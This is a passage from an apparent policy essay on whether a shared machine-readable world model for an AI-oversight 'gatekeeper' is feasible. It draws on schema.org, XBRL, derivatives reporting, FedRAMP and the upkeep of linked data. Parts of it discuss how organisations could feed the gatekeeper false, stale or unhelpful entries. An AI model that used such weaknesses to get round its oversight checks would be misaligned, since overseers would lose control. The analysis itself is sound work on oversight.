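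The founders also kept publishers' work to a minimum. Linked data requires a web identifier for every person, place or product, preferably one that other publishers use too. A schema.org publisher needs at most a few dozen standard terms, such as "musician" and "date of birth", and can describe the singer Tori Amos without an identifier. A search engine then has to work out whether two sites describe the same singer. Guha and colleagues argue that, in general, when data has many publishers and few consumers, the consumers should do the hard part. Schema.org has a property for linking an entity to a well-known page about it, but few sites used it.

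Schema.org also avoided most of the arguments over ontologies that Doctorow had predicted. The sponsoring companies made most decisions privately in the first year, before moving to public discussion and a steering committee with outside members. They also left hard questions open. For example, librarians and online shops both need to distinguish a product from an individual copy of it but do so differently, and schema.org adopted both approaches without trying to unify them.

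A gatekeeper could not accept all of these shortcuts. It could not guess which "Substation B" the hospital meant, where a search engine might. It would also need the shared identifiers and formal rules that schema.org left out so that more publishers would adopt it.

### How far the reward reached

Schema.org has kept growing. The Web Data Commons project extracts structured data from a public crawl of the web. In an announcement for the project, Brinkmann (2025) reported that 51% of 2.4 billion pages contained such data, up from 5.7% in 2010. Schema.org's vocabulary was the most popular in the two most widely used formats.

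But use is very uneven. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) describes counts from Google's crawl, which schema.org began publishing in June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026), 12 of the 958 types appear on more than 10 million domains each. Most of these 12 describe the layout of a website, such as its pages and search box. Another 485 types appear on fewer than 1,000 domains each.

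Specialist terms are rare partly because, as Schema.org's *About Usage Statistics* explains, there are few medical or government sites compared with the whole web. But even among sites that label a page as being about a disease, few describe the disease in a form that software could use. PPC Land finds the type for a medical condition on between 10,000 and 100,000 domains, but most of the detailed medical properties on fewer than 1,000.

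*A Web-scale Study of the Adoption and Evolution of the schema.org Vocabulary* (Meusel, Bizer and Paulheim, 2015), an earlier study, supports the incentive explanation more directly. It compared successive versions of the vocabulary with what sites published. Of 233 classes that schema.org added in one early period, 113 had not appeared in the study's crawls by 2014. Many of the missing classes were medical, such as those for nerves and veins. Others were meant for emails, which the crawls didn't cover.

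Google was then promoting seven classes for richer search results, and each appeared on more than 2,000 sites, with "Product" on nearly 90,000. Among the newer classes that were spreading fastest, only one appeared on more than 150 sites. Shops are far more common than sites about veins, so the reward of richer search results can't explain the whole difference.

### Tools, formats and errors

Good tools helped adoption. Most schema.org publishers now use a format called JSON-LD. W3Techs' *Usage of JSON-LD as structured data format broken down by content management* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it was on 97% of websites built with Wix, 85% of those built with Shopify and 71% of those built with WordPress, compared with about 55% of all websites. The software adds JSON-LD for the owners of these sites, so many of them have probably never heard of it.

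But software companies had a reason to build this in, since their customers wanted to stand out in search results. Academics built most semantic web tools to demonstrate ideas for papers, and Hogan notes that the systems often went offline after publication. The incentive problem may therefore partly explain the insiders' most common complaint.

Competition from simpler formats also explains only part of the low adoption. JSON-LD succeeded because it added semantic web features to JSON, a format that web developers already liked, and software can convert it to RDF. Open Graph, which has a much smaller vocabulary and mainly controls how links look on social media, is even more common. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of structured data formats* (2026) reports that 71% of websites used it in April 2026. Simplicity helped both formats spread, but they also gave publishers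 a visible benefit. A publisher who found RDF too complicated could easily switch to JSON-LD but would still have no reason to link to anyone else's data.

Unreliable publishers were a problem for anyone who wanted to reason over the data. Hogan and his collaborators found about 301,000 logical inconsistencies in a crawl of 4 million RDF documents, nearly all involving values of the wrong type. Schema.org publishers make plenty of mistakes too, and Guha and colleagues designed the vocabulary assuming that consumers would have to clean up the data. Bad data didn't stop Schema.org's adoption because search engines had the money and motivation to clean it up.

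Weak incentives and missing applications probably did the most to keep adoption of the semantic web low. Errors and disagreements did less damage because search engines could work around them, often by ignoring doubtful data. They matter more for AI oversight because a gatekeeper can't safely ignore a doubtful entry for the hospital's diesel, and blocking every affected action could soon make the gatekeeper useless.

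### Has AI changed the incentive?

"Unrethinking the Semantic Web" argues that the vision was right but came too early. AI was unfashionable in 2001, so developers built the data standards and largely forgot the agents meant to use them. Companies also centralised the web on a few platforms. Now that AI companies are building agents, Hogan and colleagues want the semantic web community to reclaim its original goal.

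They also dispute that the programme failed. Many companies run *knowledge graphs*, large collections of linked facts about things such as products and customers. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, describes more than 100 million entities and links them to over 10,000 external identifier systems. Biomedical researchers have hundreds of compatible ontologies. Hogan and colleagues quote another supporter who called the semantic web a "catastrophically successful failure", and they add "so far".

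These are successes, and Wikidata shows that people will maintain shared data without a reward from a search engine. But a company's knowledge graph has one owner, who pays for it and benefits from it, and Wikidata's contributors work on one central site. Neither required thousands of independent organisations to publish and maintain their own data, as the 2001 vision did.

Hogan and colleagues think the best agents will combine neural networks with explicit knowledge, because neither is trustworthy enough alone. These agents would need access to their users' personal data, rules about its use, and ways to verify and explain their decisions. They think most of the technical pieces exist and people only have to put them together. That may be true for Lucy and Pete, who want an appointment, but it doesn't explain why the clinic would go to the trouble of publishing its calendar.

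AI agents could supply that reason if they sent customers to businesses with good data. Some software companies are preparing for this. In May 2025 Microsoft released NLWeb, an open-source project that lets a website answer questions from people and AI agents, using schema.org data the site may already have. In September 2025 Snowflake, Salesforce and other companies launched the Open Semantic Interchange, a common format for business definitions, so that "revenue" can mean the same thing in different analytics programs. These launches show that the companies selling the software expect demand, but publishers may not expect the same.

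So far the adoption figures show no surge. In W3Techs' yearly data, the share of websites using JSON-LD rose by 4.6 to 6.8 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by 2.2 to 3.2 points a year from 2022 to 2025. It gained another 2.2 points in the first seven months of 2026, a little faster but still below the earlier pace. Growth slows once the easiest sites have joined, and these figures would miss data that companies share privately with agents. Still, if agents had given website owners a strong new reason to publish, the effect should be easier to see.

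Meanwhile, the search benefits of adding labels have been shrinking. Search Engine Journal reports that since 2023 Google has limited the special display for lists of frequently asked questions to authoritative government and health sites, and has dropped the one for how-to guides. It concludes that recent developments have weakened both of the usual arguments for adding labels, which are that they make a site more visible in search and more likely to be cited by AI. An agent that can read an ordinary page also has less need for labels.

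### Who would gain from an oversight model?

The plant owner would have the clearest reason to contribute to a shared model of the grid. An AI system that scheduled repairs could save the owner money, and the gatekeeper couldn't approve the schedule without data about the plant. But the owner would have to reveal when the plant will be offline, which electricity traders and competitors would like to know. The operator would get fewer overloads in return for sharing data it mostly collects anyway.

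The hospital has less reason to contribute. Contributing would protect it from shutdowns that ignore its needs, but its staff would have to keep the entries up to date. If it published its diesel supply, an attacker could work out how long it could survive without the grid. If an entry were wrong and a patient died in a blackout, people might blame the hospital, whereas they would probably blame someone else if it had never contributed. The town would also benefit from a safer grid whether or not the hospital took part, so each organisation could hope the others would do the work.

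Doctorow's warning about lying applies here too. The hospital loses little when the gatekeeper refuses a shutdown, so it would be tempted to report that it has two hours of diesel when it has 24. The plant owner would be tempted to exaggerate the danger of keeping a turbine running.

Fact-checkers have tried something similar, publishing structured data mainly for the public's benefit. For about ten years they labelled their articles with ClaimReview, a schema.org type that let search engines and social media find and display fact-checks. In June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it was retiring its ClaimReview display and several other "lesser-used displays". *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, objected that the change would make reliable information harder to find. Google controlled much of the benefit fact-checkers got from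 labelling and could withdraw it. According to PPC Land, ClaimReview was on between 1,000 and 10,000 domains in May 2026, although there were never many fact-checkers.

AI developers would be the closest equivalent to the search engines in AI oversight. There are few of them, and they have the money to buy the hospital's data or clean it themselves. But Google gave better search listings to sites that supplied structured data because the data improved its own product. A gatekeeper mostly restricts what a developer's product can do, so a developer would have a similar reason to fund the data only if it couldn't sell the product without a gatekeeper.

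## Could a legal requirement supply the missing incentive?

A law could require AI developers to use a gatekeeper and the hospital to publish how much diesel it has. Neither would then need a reward like the better search listings that spread schema.org. Regulators already require machine-readable data in other fields. The results suggest that a mandate can get almost everyone to take part if the data is cheap to produce and the regulator can turn away anyone who doesn't supply it. Mandates have done less to make the data accurate. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States require nothing close to a shared world model.

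### Company accounts

In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring publicly traded companies to file their financial statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). XBRL attaches a standard tag to each figure so that software can tell, for example, that a number is a company's net income for 2025 in dollars. At first, companies filed the tags separately. Between 2019 and 2021 the SEC phased in Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the document that people read.

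The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of staff analyses of tagging, counts 5,658 companies that filed under the mandate for the 2020 fiscal year. The mandate has also spread beyond financial statements, and 43 of the 55 forms under the main disclosure laws now require some machine-readable data, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026).

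The companies pay for the tagging, and investors and researchers download the data free. In a 2018 survey that the SEC cites, small companies that outsourced the whole job paid a median of $2,500 a year. The SEC estimated in 2023 that larger companies typically pay $5,000 to $30,000 a year for outside services and software, in addition to their own staff's time. The SEC also cites studies that found benefits for the companies, such as cheaper borrowing, but few companies would have volunteered to pay for something that mainly helps other people read their accounts.

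Tagging is this cheap because companies already had to prepare the accounts, under accounting rules that defined terms such as "revenue" long before XBRL existed. Similarly, the hospital presumably measures its diesel already. But few organisations have a tested model of how their equipment would behave in an emergency, so a law requiring causal models would require new research, which would cost more than $2,500 a year.

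Getting companies to file did not make the filings accurate. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* lists reminders from 2016 and 2019 about figures tagged at the wrong scale. SEC staff were still finding such errors in 2025. XBRL US (2025), a non-profit that supports the standard, relayed their example of a company that reported $78 million of publicly held shares in its document but tagged the value as $78.

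Automated checks have helped. XBRL US has a committee that writes them, including one that flags a negative value where only a positive one makes sense, and companies can run the checks for free before they file. By October 2026, according to XBRL US, the committee had approved 202 checks. XBRL US (2016) reported that the errors its first checks covered fell by 64% in a year, but that figure excludes errors the checks could not detect. A similar check on the grid would catch a hospital that entered 2,400 hours of diesel instead of 24, but not a plausible entry that was out of date.

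XBRL International's *ESMA takes stock of corporate reporting enforcement across the EEA* reports that European regulators checked the tagging of 613 companies by hand and took action against 13%, mostly by requiring corrections in future filings. Some companies had picked a wrong or overly broad tag, and others had left figures untagged. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, explains that regulators chose companies partly based on risk, so the rate for all companies is probably lower.

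XBRL also lets a company create its own tags, which brings back some of the ontology mismatch that a standard is supposed to remove. The SEC permits this only when no standard tag fits, but the law firm Cooley lists needless custom tags in *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*. On average, 18% of a company's tags were custom in 2017. In 2024, after 15 years of the mandate, the figure was 17%, according to XBRL US (2025), although the SEC had slightly changed which tags it counted. The EU requires companies to map each custom tag to the standard tag with the closest broader meaning, but its regulators still find problems with these mappings.

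Tags remain useful even though AI systems can read an ordinary annual report. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes a test on 5,000 reports in which AI made errors 9% of the time when it worked from XBRL, compared with 16% from web pages and 18% from plain text. XBRL helped most by recording amounts in full dollars, so the AI rarely confused thousands with millions. This benefit depends on accurate tags, since an AI system that relied on the $78 tag would be wrong by a factor of a million.

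XBRL tags describe what is in a document. Software can use them to check whether figures add up, but not to predict how closing a factory would affect a company's profits the next year.

### Derivatives trades

The Common Domain Model comes closer to describing how things change. It is an open-source model of financial trades that the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, began developing in the late 2010s. ISDA now maintains it with two other trade bodies through FINOS, a foundation for open-source financial software. Given an event and a trade's current terms, the model's code returns the new terms. For example, if two banks agree to cancel half of a $100 million interest-rate swap, the code returns a $50 million swap and a record of the change.

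Like a world model, this has a state, an action and a next state, but here the contract determines the next state. When two banks agree to halve a swap, the agreement itself halves it, so nobody needs evidence for the result. By contrast, the grid operator and the plant owner can't decide by agreement how much electricity the town will use after the plant shuts down.

The legal pressure came from rules, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, that require firms to report their derivatives trades. Each firm had to write its own code to apply them, so two banks could report the same trade differently. ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting project replaces these separate interpretations with one that member firms agree on and publish as code. The code takes a trade described in the Common Domain Model, works out what information the regulator requires, and fills in the report. The first version,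 released in late 2022, covered US rules, and ISDA has since added rules from Europe and Asia.

Regulators require the reports but let firms choose how to produce them. BNP Paribas was an early user of the shared code, which the trade bodies and their members pay for. Each bank must also convert its own trade records into the common model, which may use up much of the saving for a bank with old systems. Banks still have a good reason to join, because a bank that misreads a rule on its own is more exposed than one that reads it the same way as everyone else. But a shared reading protects the public less than it seems to, since all the banks could be making the same mistake.

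This precedent is encouraging for AI oversight in one respect. A duty to report gave competing firms a reason to build a shared model, so regulators did not have to design it themselves. Regulators may soon do more of this work. XBRL International reported in October 2026 that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was planning machine-readable rules as it prepared for AI agents to act for more customers.

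### Cloud security

FedRAMP is the US programme that vets cloud services before federal agencies use them. Under its older procedure, Rev5, a provider writes a long security plan, usually in Word, and officials read it. FedRAMP and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted to replace these plans with files in OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. An agency's software could then read which safeguards a service has and how the provider implements them.

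FedRAMP dates the start of this work to 2016, and the first full version of OSCAL came out in 2021. In July 2024 a White House memo, which FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation* reproduces, gave agencies two years to ensure their tools could read and produce OSCAL or a successor. But the instruction was to agencies, and providers could keep submitting Word files. In 2025 FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations, and no provider had used OSCAL.

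FedRAMP attributed this to a "chicken or the egg problem", in which agencies had no machine-readable files to use until providers produced some. Linked data had stalled in much the same way. *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a presentation from the OSCAL Foundation, which promotes the language, also reports that users found OSCAL too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools, and that its flexibility made it ambiguous. Semantic web developers would recognise these complaints.

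Early in 2026 FedRAMP proposed requiring new Rev5 applications to be machine-readable from the end of September. Existing providers that had not converted would lose their certification a year later. Providers would also have to update their files by the end of the month after any significant change. A large majority of the public comments expressed deep concern. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) moved the deadlines into 2027 and limited the full requirement to the services with the highest security rating. Even those services would have to add significant changes to their files only twice a year.

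FedRAMP also declined to build software for the providers, because building it would have taken several years and cost at least three to five times its budget. The providers therefore pay for the conversion, with some free help from non-profits such as the OSCAL Foundation.

The final rules took effect in July 2026 and require a simpler format from more providers. They replace the Word and Excel templates with simplified JSON files and make OSCAL optional in some cases, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Schellman's *The New FedRAMP Era is Here* (2026), a summary from a firm that assesses providers, explains that security decisions, change notices and vulnerability reports all need a JSON version as well as a human-readable one. According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, the last grace periods end on 1 February 2028, and any provider not following the rules by then will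 lose its certification.

A newer procedure, 20x, has required machine-readable data from the start. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported one full certification at the middle level, seven at a new entry level and about 26 from the pilot phase as of early November 2026. Nearly 100 more products were in process. By comparison, more than 500 services have Rev5 certifications. New applicants can design their systems around the requirement, but established providers have years of documents to convert, and there were enough of them to get the rules softened.

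OSCAL files mostly describe documents, and the change notices describe events. Software couldn't use either to predict what an attacker could reach if a particular safeguard failed. FedRAMP also encourages providers to replace written descriptions with "deterministic telemetry", readings that software takes directly from the system, and its proposal excluded anything that generative AI had written. Such readings, like those from a sensor in the hospital's tank, should improve accuracy more than another reporting format would.

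### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers, for example, a model's design, training and testing. The list of required contents is longer for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Neither kind of documentation has to be machine-readable. The Act does use that term elsewhere, for the marks that identify AI-generated content and for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, which could help investigators work out what went wrong. But the Act sets no common language for these logs, and the logs cover only past events, so they don't provide predictions.

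California and New York have laws that require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the state's law, the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, on the same page as its *Time for a Change* (2026). But developers can meet these requirements with ordinary documents.

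Researchers have built vocabularies that could make such documents machine-readable. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis published in 2022, expresses concepts from the AI Act and international risk standards in semantic web languages. Software can use AIRO to check whether a system is likely to count as high-risk, based on its field of use, purpose, capability, users and the people it affects. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, from a W3C community group, has extensions for AI and for the Act. The Act doesn't require either vocabulary, and both have been used mainly in research and prototypes.

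SPDX has a better starting point because companies already use it to list the components of ordinary software. Version 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, added an optional AI profile with fields for a model's limitations, energy use and safety risk. The risk field has four values, from low to serious. That rating is useful in an inventory, but it would be almost no help to a gatekeeper deciding whether the plant can close at 3 a.m. on Tuesday.

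Meanwhile, the AI companies are adopting a form of oversight that relies on people. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like that of its own staff. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The evaluators publish their findings in prose, and both companies can have some confidential information removed.

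An evaluator who discovers an unexpected problem can explain it in a written report, while a standard form would have no field for it. But a gatekeeper can't check thousands of proposed actions a day against a written report, and anyone comparing two companies has to interpret both reports. The evaluators might be more useful to a shared world model as inspectors, checking whether a company's entries are true.

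### A mandate for the grid

If a law required the operator, the plant owner and the hospital to keep a shared model of the grid up to date, none of them could wait for the others to do the work. The hospital could also cite the law if anyone asked why it had disclosed its diesel supply, although an attacker could still exploit the information unless the law restricted who could see it.

The law would also need a way to detect false entries. Anyone can compare the $78 tag with the $78 million in the same company's document, but nothing in the shared model shows the true level of the hospital's tank. Penalties can deter some lying. For example, the SEC analysed machine-readable data in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in October 2024. But on the grid, a penalty might come long after the blackout. If the law punished the hospital only for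 overstating its supply, the hospital would have even more reason to understate it, and the gatekeeper would block safe shutdowns.

Organisations can also comply without being helpful. FedRAMP recalls that when NIST reviewed federal agencies' computer security plans in 1990, it couldn't tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". The plant owner could similarly declare that the plant might be unavailable at any time in March. This would be true and protect the owner's commercial secrets, but it would be almost useless for planning. A regulator could demand exact dates, but for anything more complicated it would need enough expertise to recognise a good answer.

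Regulators take time to agree even within one country. A US law of December 2022 told nine financial agencies to adopt common data standards, including shared identifiers for basic things such as companies, places and dates. The agencies published a proposal in August 2024 and received more than 150 comment letters. By June 2026 the SEC had voted for the final standards, but each agency still had to write its own rules to apply them. A shared world model for powerful AI would require governments to agree on much harder things, such as what counts as harm, and ARIA's programme has lowered its expectations of an international consensus on gatekeepers. A developer could avoid one country's gatekeeper requirement by offering its system in a country without one.

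The grid avoids most of this difficulty because a single national regulator can often set rules for everyone connected to it. That regulator could refuse to let an AI system control a power plant until the owner, the operator and the hospital had supplied their parts of the model. No regulator has similar authority over everything a general-purpose AI system might do.

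## What does it cost to keep a shared model current?

Even if a law required the operator, the plant owner and the hospital to fill in a shared model of the grid, somebody would have to keep it accurate for as long as the gatekeeper used it. For a regional grid, this might take only a few full-time employees. Few publishers of linked data planned for this upkeep, and most of the public query services they set up have gone offline. The large shared models that have lasted are maintained by paid staff and used by people who need them for their daily work.

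### Four kinds of cost

*Towards a Killer App for the Semantic Web* (Alani, Kalfoglou and colleagues, 2005) divides the costs of joining the semantic web into four kinds. One is *conversion*, which means developing an ontology and putting existing data into the new format. Designing the ontology, "the fun bit", costs far less than filling it with enough data to be useful. The hospital, for example, would have to go through its wiring diagrams to find out which wards depend on which supply.

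*Maintenance* is upkeep, and Alani and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how much it would cost over time.

*Restructuring* costs arise because organisations arrange their work around how they handle information. If the hospital's engineers record fuel deliveries on paper, they have to change their routine so that each delivery also updates the model.

*Transaction* costs are the costs of finding information and doing business with other firms. Alani and colleagues expected the semantic web to reduce them, since a firm that can look up its suppliers' data automatically needs fewer managers to coordinate with them. But the firm would first have to pay to convert its own data, and might lose trade secrets by publishing it.

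Organisations can share some of these costs. Alani and colleagues suggested that one firm could build an ontology for its whole industry, license it to the others and maintain it. They also expected simple ontologies to spread because they are cheaper to maintain. A gatekeeper would benefit more from sharing than from simplicity, because an ontology too simple to distinguish half power from full power would be no use for approving a shutdown.

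### Estimating the effort

ONTOCOM, the Ontology Cost Model, is an attempt to put numbers on this work. Simperl, Tempich and Sure (2006), in *ONTOCOM*, adapted methods that software companies use to predict how long a program will take to write. Their formula is

PM = A × Size^α × CD₁ × CD₂ × … × CDₙ

- *PM* is the effort in person-months.
- *Size* is the number of entities in the ontology, in thousands. It includes concepts, relations, rules and any individual examples that people enter by hand.
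- *A* is the effort for an ontology of 1,000 entities when everything else about the project is normal.
- *α* determines how fast the effort grows with size. If α is 1, doubling the size doubles the effort. A smaller α means that large ontologies cost less per entity.
- Each *CD* is a cost driver, a multiplier for something that makes the project easier or harder. It equals 1 in a normal project. For the complexity of the concepts, experts initially chose values from 0.28 for a plain list to 1.72 for an ontology with many constraints and no standard patterns to follow. Other drivers cover the difficulty of testing the ontology, the team's experience and how often its members change.

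Simperl and colleagues calibrated the formula by combining the experts' estimates with data from interviews about 36 real projects. They found an α of 0.5, so an ontology with 4,000 entities should take only twice as much work as one with 1,000. They concluded that very large ontologies are affordable, but half the ontologies in their sample had about 330 entities or fewer, and they had little data on ontologies with more than 1,000. The predictions were also rough, and a quarter of the projects differed from them by more than 75%. *ONTOCOM revisited* recalibrated the model in 2009 with 148 projects.

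The original calibration also omitted two cost drivers that would matter a great deal for a shared world model. Most of the projects had only one site, and the teams had been stable, so Simperl and colleagues couldn't estimate the effects of spreading the work over several sites or of staff turnover. A model of the grid would have contributors in many places, and over 20 years most of them would change jobs.

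Reusing existing ontologies saved little of the expected time, because most of the people interviewed had major difficulties translating and modifying them. The plant owner might therefore gain less than it hoped from reusing another power company's ontology.

This calibration covers only building an ontology. *Ontology Engineering Cost Estimation with ONTOCOM* (Paslaru Bontas and Mochol, 2006) gives upkeep a separate term with the same form, where Size is the number of items people expect to modify. The term's extra cost drivers include how complex the modifications are, how easy the ontology is to understand and how unfamiliar it is to the people changing it. But the multipliers were experts' starting values, which Paslaru Bontas and Mochol had not yet tested against data from real projects.

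### A year of upkeep

Suppose the shared model of the grid has 100,000 statements, 5% of them change each year, and an engineer takes half an hour to review each change. Reviewing the 5,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs.

ONTOCOM's α of 0.5 seems too optimistic for upkeep, because it would mean that four times as many changes take only twice as long. A team that builds an ontology in one go can reuse its own patterns, but changes to the grid happen one at a time in different organisations, and somebody may have to call the hospital about each one. It is safer to assume that four times as many changes would take 10,000 hours.

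Someone also has to notice when a statement is out of date. If staff confirmed each of the other 95,000 statements once a year, at one minute each, the work would take nearly 1,600 more hours. Sensors could do part of this checking, and AI systems might do much of the rest.

Neither figure includes hosting or mapping. If 20 organisations each kept their own ontology and mapped it directly to all the others, they would have 190 pairs of ontologies to keep aligned. Mapping each one to a common ontology would reduce this to 20 pairs, but a change to the common ontology could affect all 20.

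Upkeep may be a serious obstacle even though a few salaries are a small expense for a power company, because neglect does damage quickly. After one year without upkeep, 5% of the statements would be out of date. If approving a shutdown depended on ten statements, each equally likely to have changed and independent of the others, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was wrong.

### How much linked data is still online?

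Researchers have repeatedly tested whether published linked data is still available. *SPARQL Web-Querying Infrastructure* (Buil-Aranda and colleagues, 2013) describes hourly queries sent to each of 427 public SPARQL endpoints listed in the DataHub catalogue from February 2011 to April 2013. Each query checked only whether the collection contained any triple. *SPARQLES* (Vandenbussche, Umbrich and colleagues, 2016) describes a monitoring service that continued these tests, and *Fostering a Lively and Tenacious Web of Data* (Hogan, 2022) reports its later results.

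In *A More Decentralized Vision for Linked Data*, Polleres, Kamdar and colleagues (2018) also started from DataHub. They tried to retrieve every web address it listed for linked datasets, including endpoints, downloadable files and descriptions. The newest count is in *Eat your own KR*, by Maillot, Faron and colleagues (2025), who maintain an automatic index of public endpoints.

| Date | Source | What they tested | Result |
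|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Buil-Aranda and colleagues | Endpoints on DataHub | 83% available on average |
| April 2013 | Buil-Aranda and colleagues | Endpoints on DataHub | 51% available on average |
| 2018 | Polleres and colleagues | 5,435 listed resources | 1,917 retrievable (35%) |
| 2018 | Polleres and colleagues | 444 listed endpoint addresses | 195 answered a trivial query (44%) |
| December 2022 | Hogan | Endpoints once available and listed on DataHub | More than half offline, apparently for good |
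| August 2025 | Maillot and colleagues | 870 known endpoints | About 300 available at a time (34%) |

These figures don't form a single trend, because the lists differ and a catalogue that never deletes dead entries will look worse every year. Polleres and colleagues also counted only what a program could retrieve without help. They found that a person could track down some of the missing data, but a gatekeeper would have the same limits as their program.

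Availability also differed sharply between endpoints, which the averages don't show. Over the 27 months of hourly tests, about 29% of endpoints were available no more than 5% of the time, and most of these never responded. Another 32% were available at least 99% of the time. DBpedia, a popular collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia, averaged 96%. Publishers can therefore run a reliable endpoint, and most either did so or largely gave up.

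Buil-Aranda and colleagues note that when an application needs several endpoints at once, its availability is roughly the product of theirs. If the operator, the plant owner and the hospital each ran a service that was up 95% of the time, and the services failed independently, all three would be up at once only 86% of the time. With ten organisations, the figure would be 60%. The gatekeeper could avoid this problem by keeping local copies of the data, but then it might not notice that a copy was out of date.

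### Online but out of date

Many linked datasets are copies converted from other sources, and Hogan points out that their publishers often update them irregularly. When he wrote in 2022, LinkedGeoData, a widely used conversion of the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, had not been updated since 2015. Outdated data is worse for a gatekeeper than a dead endpoint. If the hospital's service goes offline, the gatekeeper can refuse the shutdown or ask a person, but if the service keeps returning last year's data, the gatekeeper has no sign that anything is wrong.

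Publishers could reduce the danger by stating who maintains their data and when they last updated it, but few do. *A Framework to Assess Knowledge Graphs Accountability* (2023) describes a June 2023 experiment in which only 26 of the 336 endpoints queried supplied any such information. On average, those 26 answered 12% of the questions about maintenance, compared with 41% of those about how people could use the data.

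Descriptions of datasets need upkeep too. *Navigating the LOD Subclouds* (Tuozzo, 2025) compares a November 2024 snapshot of the main linked-data catalogue with earlier surveys. The share of government datasets with a standard file describing their contents fell from 42% in 2014 to less than 3% in 2024. Over the same decade, the share of all datasets that offered a downloadable copy rose from 8% to 25%, while the share with a working endpoint stayed at about 10%. Downloadable files are much cheaper to host, but users have to get the latest version themselves.

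### Large institutions gave up too

Wikidata's query service can send parts of a query to other endpoints on an approved list. In February 2026, Wikimedia's staff removed addresses that no longer worked. The *Remove endpoints* ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker, lists 20 endpoints. It is dated 16 February and marked as resolved.

The 20 include endpoints for the UK's official statistics, its national mapping agency, the British Museum, the British Library's national bibliography and two Dutch government registers. Another of the 20 belonged to the European Bioinformatics Institute, whose endpoints Polleres and colleagues described as a promising sign in 2018.

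The developers identified these endpoints after only a week without a response, but Lydia Pintscher of Wikimedia Deutschland then selected the ones they could safely remove permanently. Some of the services may have moved to new addresses, but a program that relied on an old address would still have stopped working.

All of these institutions still exist, and most of them surely still maintain the underlying data. The British Museum, for example, still catalogues its collection. The institutions let an additional service for outsiders lapse, which they could do without disrupting their own work.

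### Why upkeep stopped

Hogan traces many of the losses to the excitement of the late 2000s, when companies, governments and researchers published linked data without deciding who would maintain it. Fewer people used it than the publishers had hoped, and hosting costs became hard to justify. Some datasets were student projects, and others lost their maintainer when a researcher changed jobs. Academic journals rewarded people for publishing a dataset but not for keeping it online. Hogan admits he has let datasets of his own disappear for some of these reasons.

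Polleres and colleagues observe that the chance to appear in a well-known diagram of linked datasets was enough of an incentive for people to publish data, but nothing comparable encouraged them to maintain its quality. They also note that European and American funders seldom pay for joint transatlantic projects, and that EU projects favour partners with different expertise. Groups with overlapping datasets therefore had little chance to maintain them together.

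Public endpoints are also unusually expensive to run. An ordinary web server sends pages that already exist, but an endpoint has to compute an answer to whatever query a user sends. A single complicated query can keep the server busy for a long time, and the publisher pays for the computing. Vandenbussche and colleagues add that in 2016 they knew of no public endpoint that offered the standard forms of ontology reasoning. To learn that the hospital depends on Line 7, a user would have had to download the data and apply the rule on their own computer.

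Outsourcing the hosting can make the problem worse, because several endpoints may then depend on one company. The company Talis hosted endpoints for the BBC's music data, the BBC's programme data and MusicBrainz, a music encyclopedia, and all three disappeared when it discontinued the service. According to Hogan, 15 datasets in the main catalogue still linked to the company's defunct website in 2022.

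AI may now be raising the cost of hosting. In *Did AI Crawlers Kill SPARQL Federation?*, Taelman and Crum (2026) tried three queries that had worked for years, each combining data from several sources. All three failed within a second, after 30 to 116 requests, because Wikidata, DBpedia and the protein database UniProt now limit how quickly one user can send requests. Taelman and Crum suspect that the limits are a response to AI companies' crawlers, which download huge amounts of web data, but they had not confirmed this with the databases' operators. They suggest that publishers may eventually have to charge for each request.

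A gatekeeper could avoid these limits through a private agreement with each data provider. The organisations would then need to decide who pays for enough computing power to answer the gatekeeper's queries at any hour, including during a storm, when every operator is sending queries at once.

### What lasted, and who paid

The Gene Ontology is probably the best example of successful upkeep. It gives biologists a common vocabulary for what genes do, so that they can compare a gene in a mouse with one in a fruit fly. Polleres and colleagues call it arguably the most important ontology in biomedicine and attribute its success to five things:

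1. It has a dedicated development team with continuous funding.
2. The team built a community of biologists from different fields and let their needs guide the work.
3. Its documentation explains how to use the ontology and how the team maintains it.
4. The developers follow consistent principles.
5. Automated software checks the quality of the ontology.

Only the last two are mainly technical. The first depends heavily on the US National Institutes of Health, the Gene Ontology's main funder, so a change in government policy can endanger it. In 2025 the US government cancelled grants to Harvard University, which cut off a major source of funding for FlyBase, the fruit-fly database that helped found the Gene Ontology.

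SNOMED CT has a broader financial base. It is a vocabulary of several hundred thousand medical concepts, which hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. SNOMED International, a non-profit organisation, owns it and employs the central team. More than 40 member countries pay annual fees based on their national wealth, so their health services can use the vocabulary without paying for each copy. The system could survive if one country withdrew. Hospitals would also find it difficult to stop using the vocabulary because it is part of patients' records.

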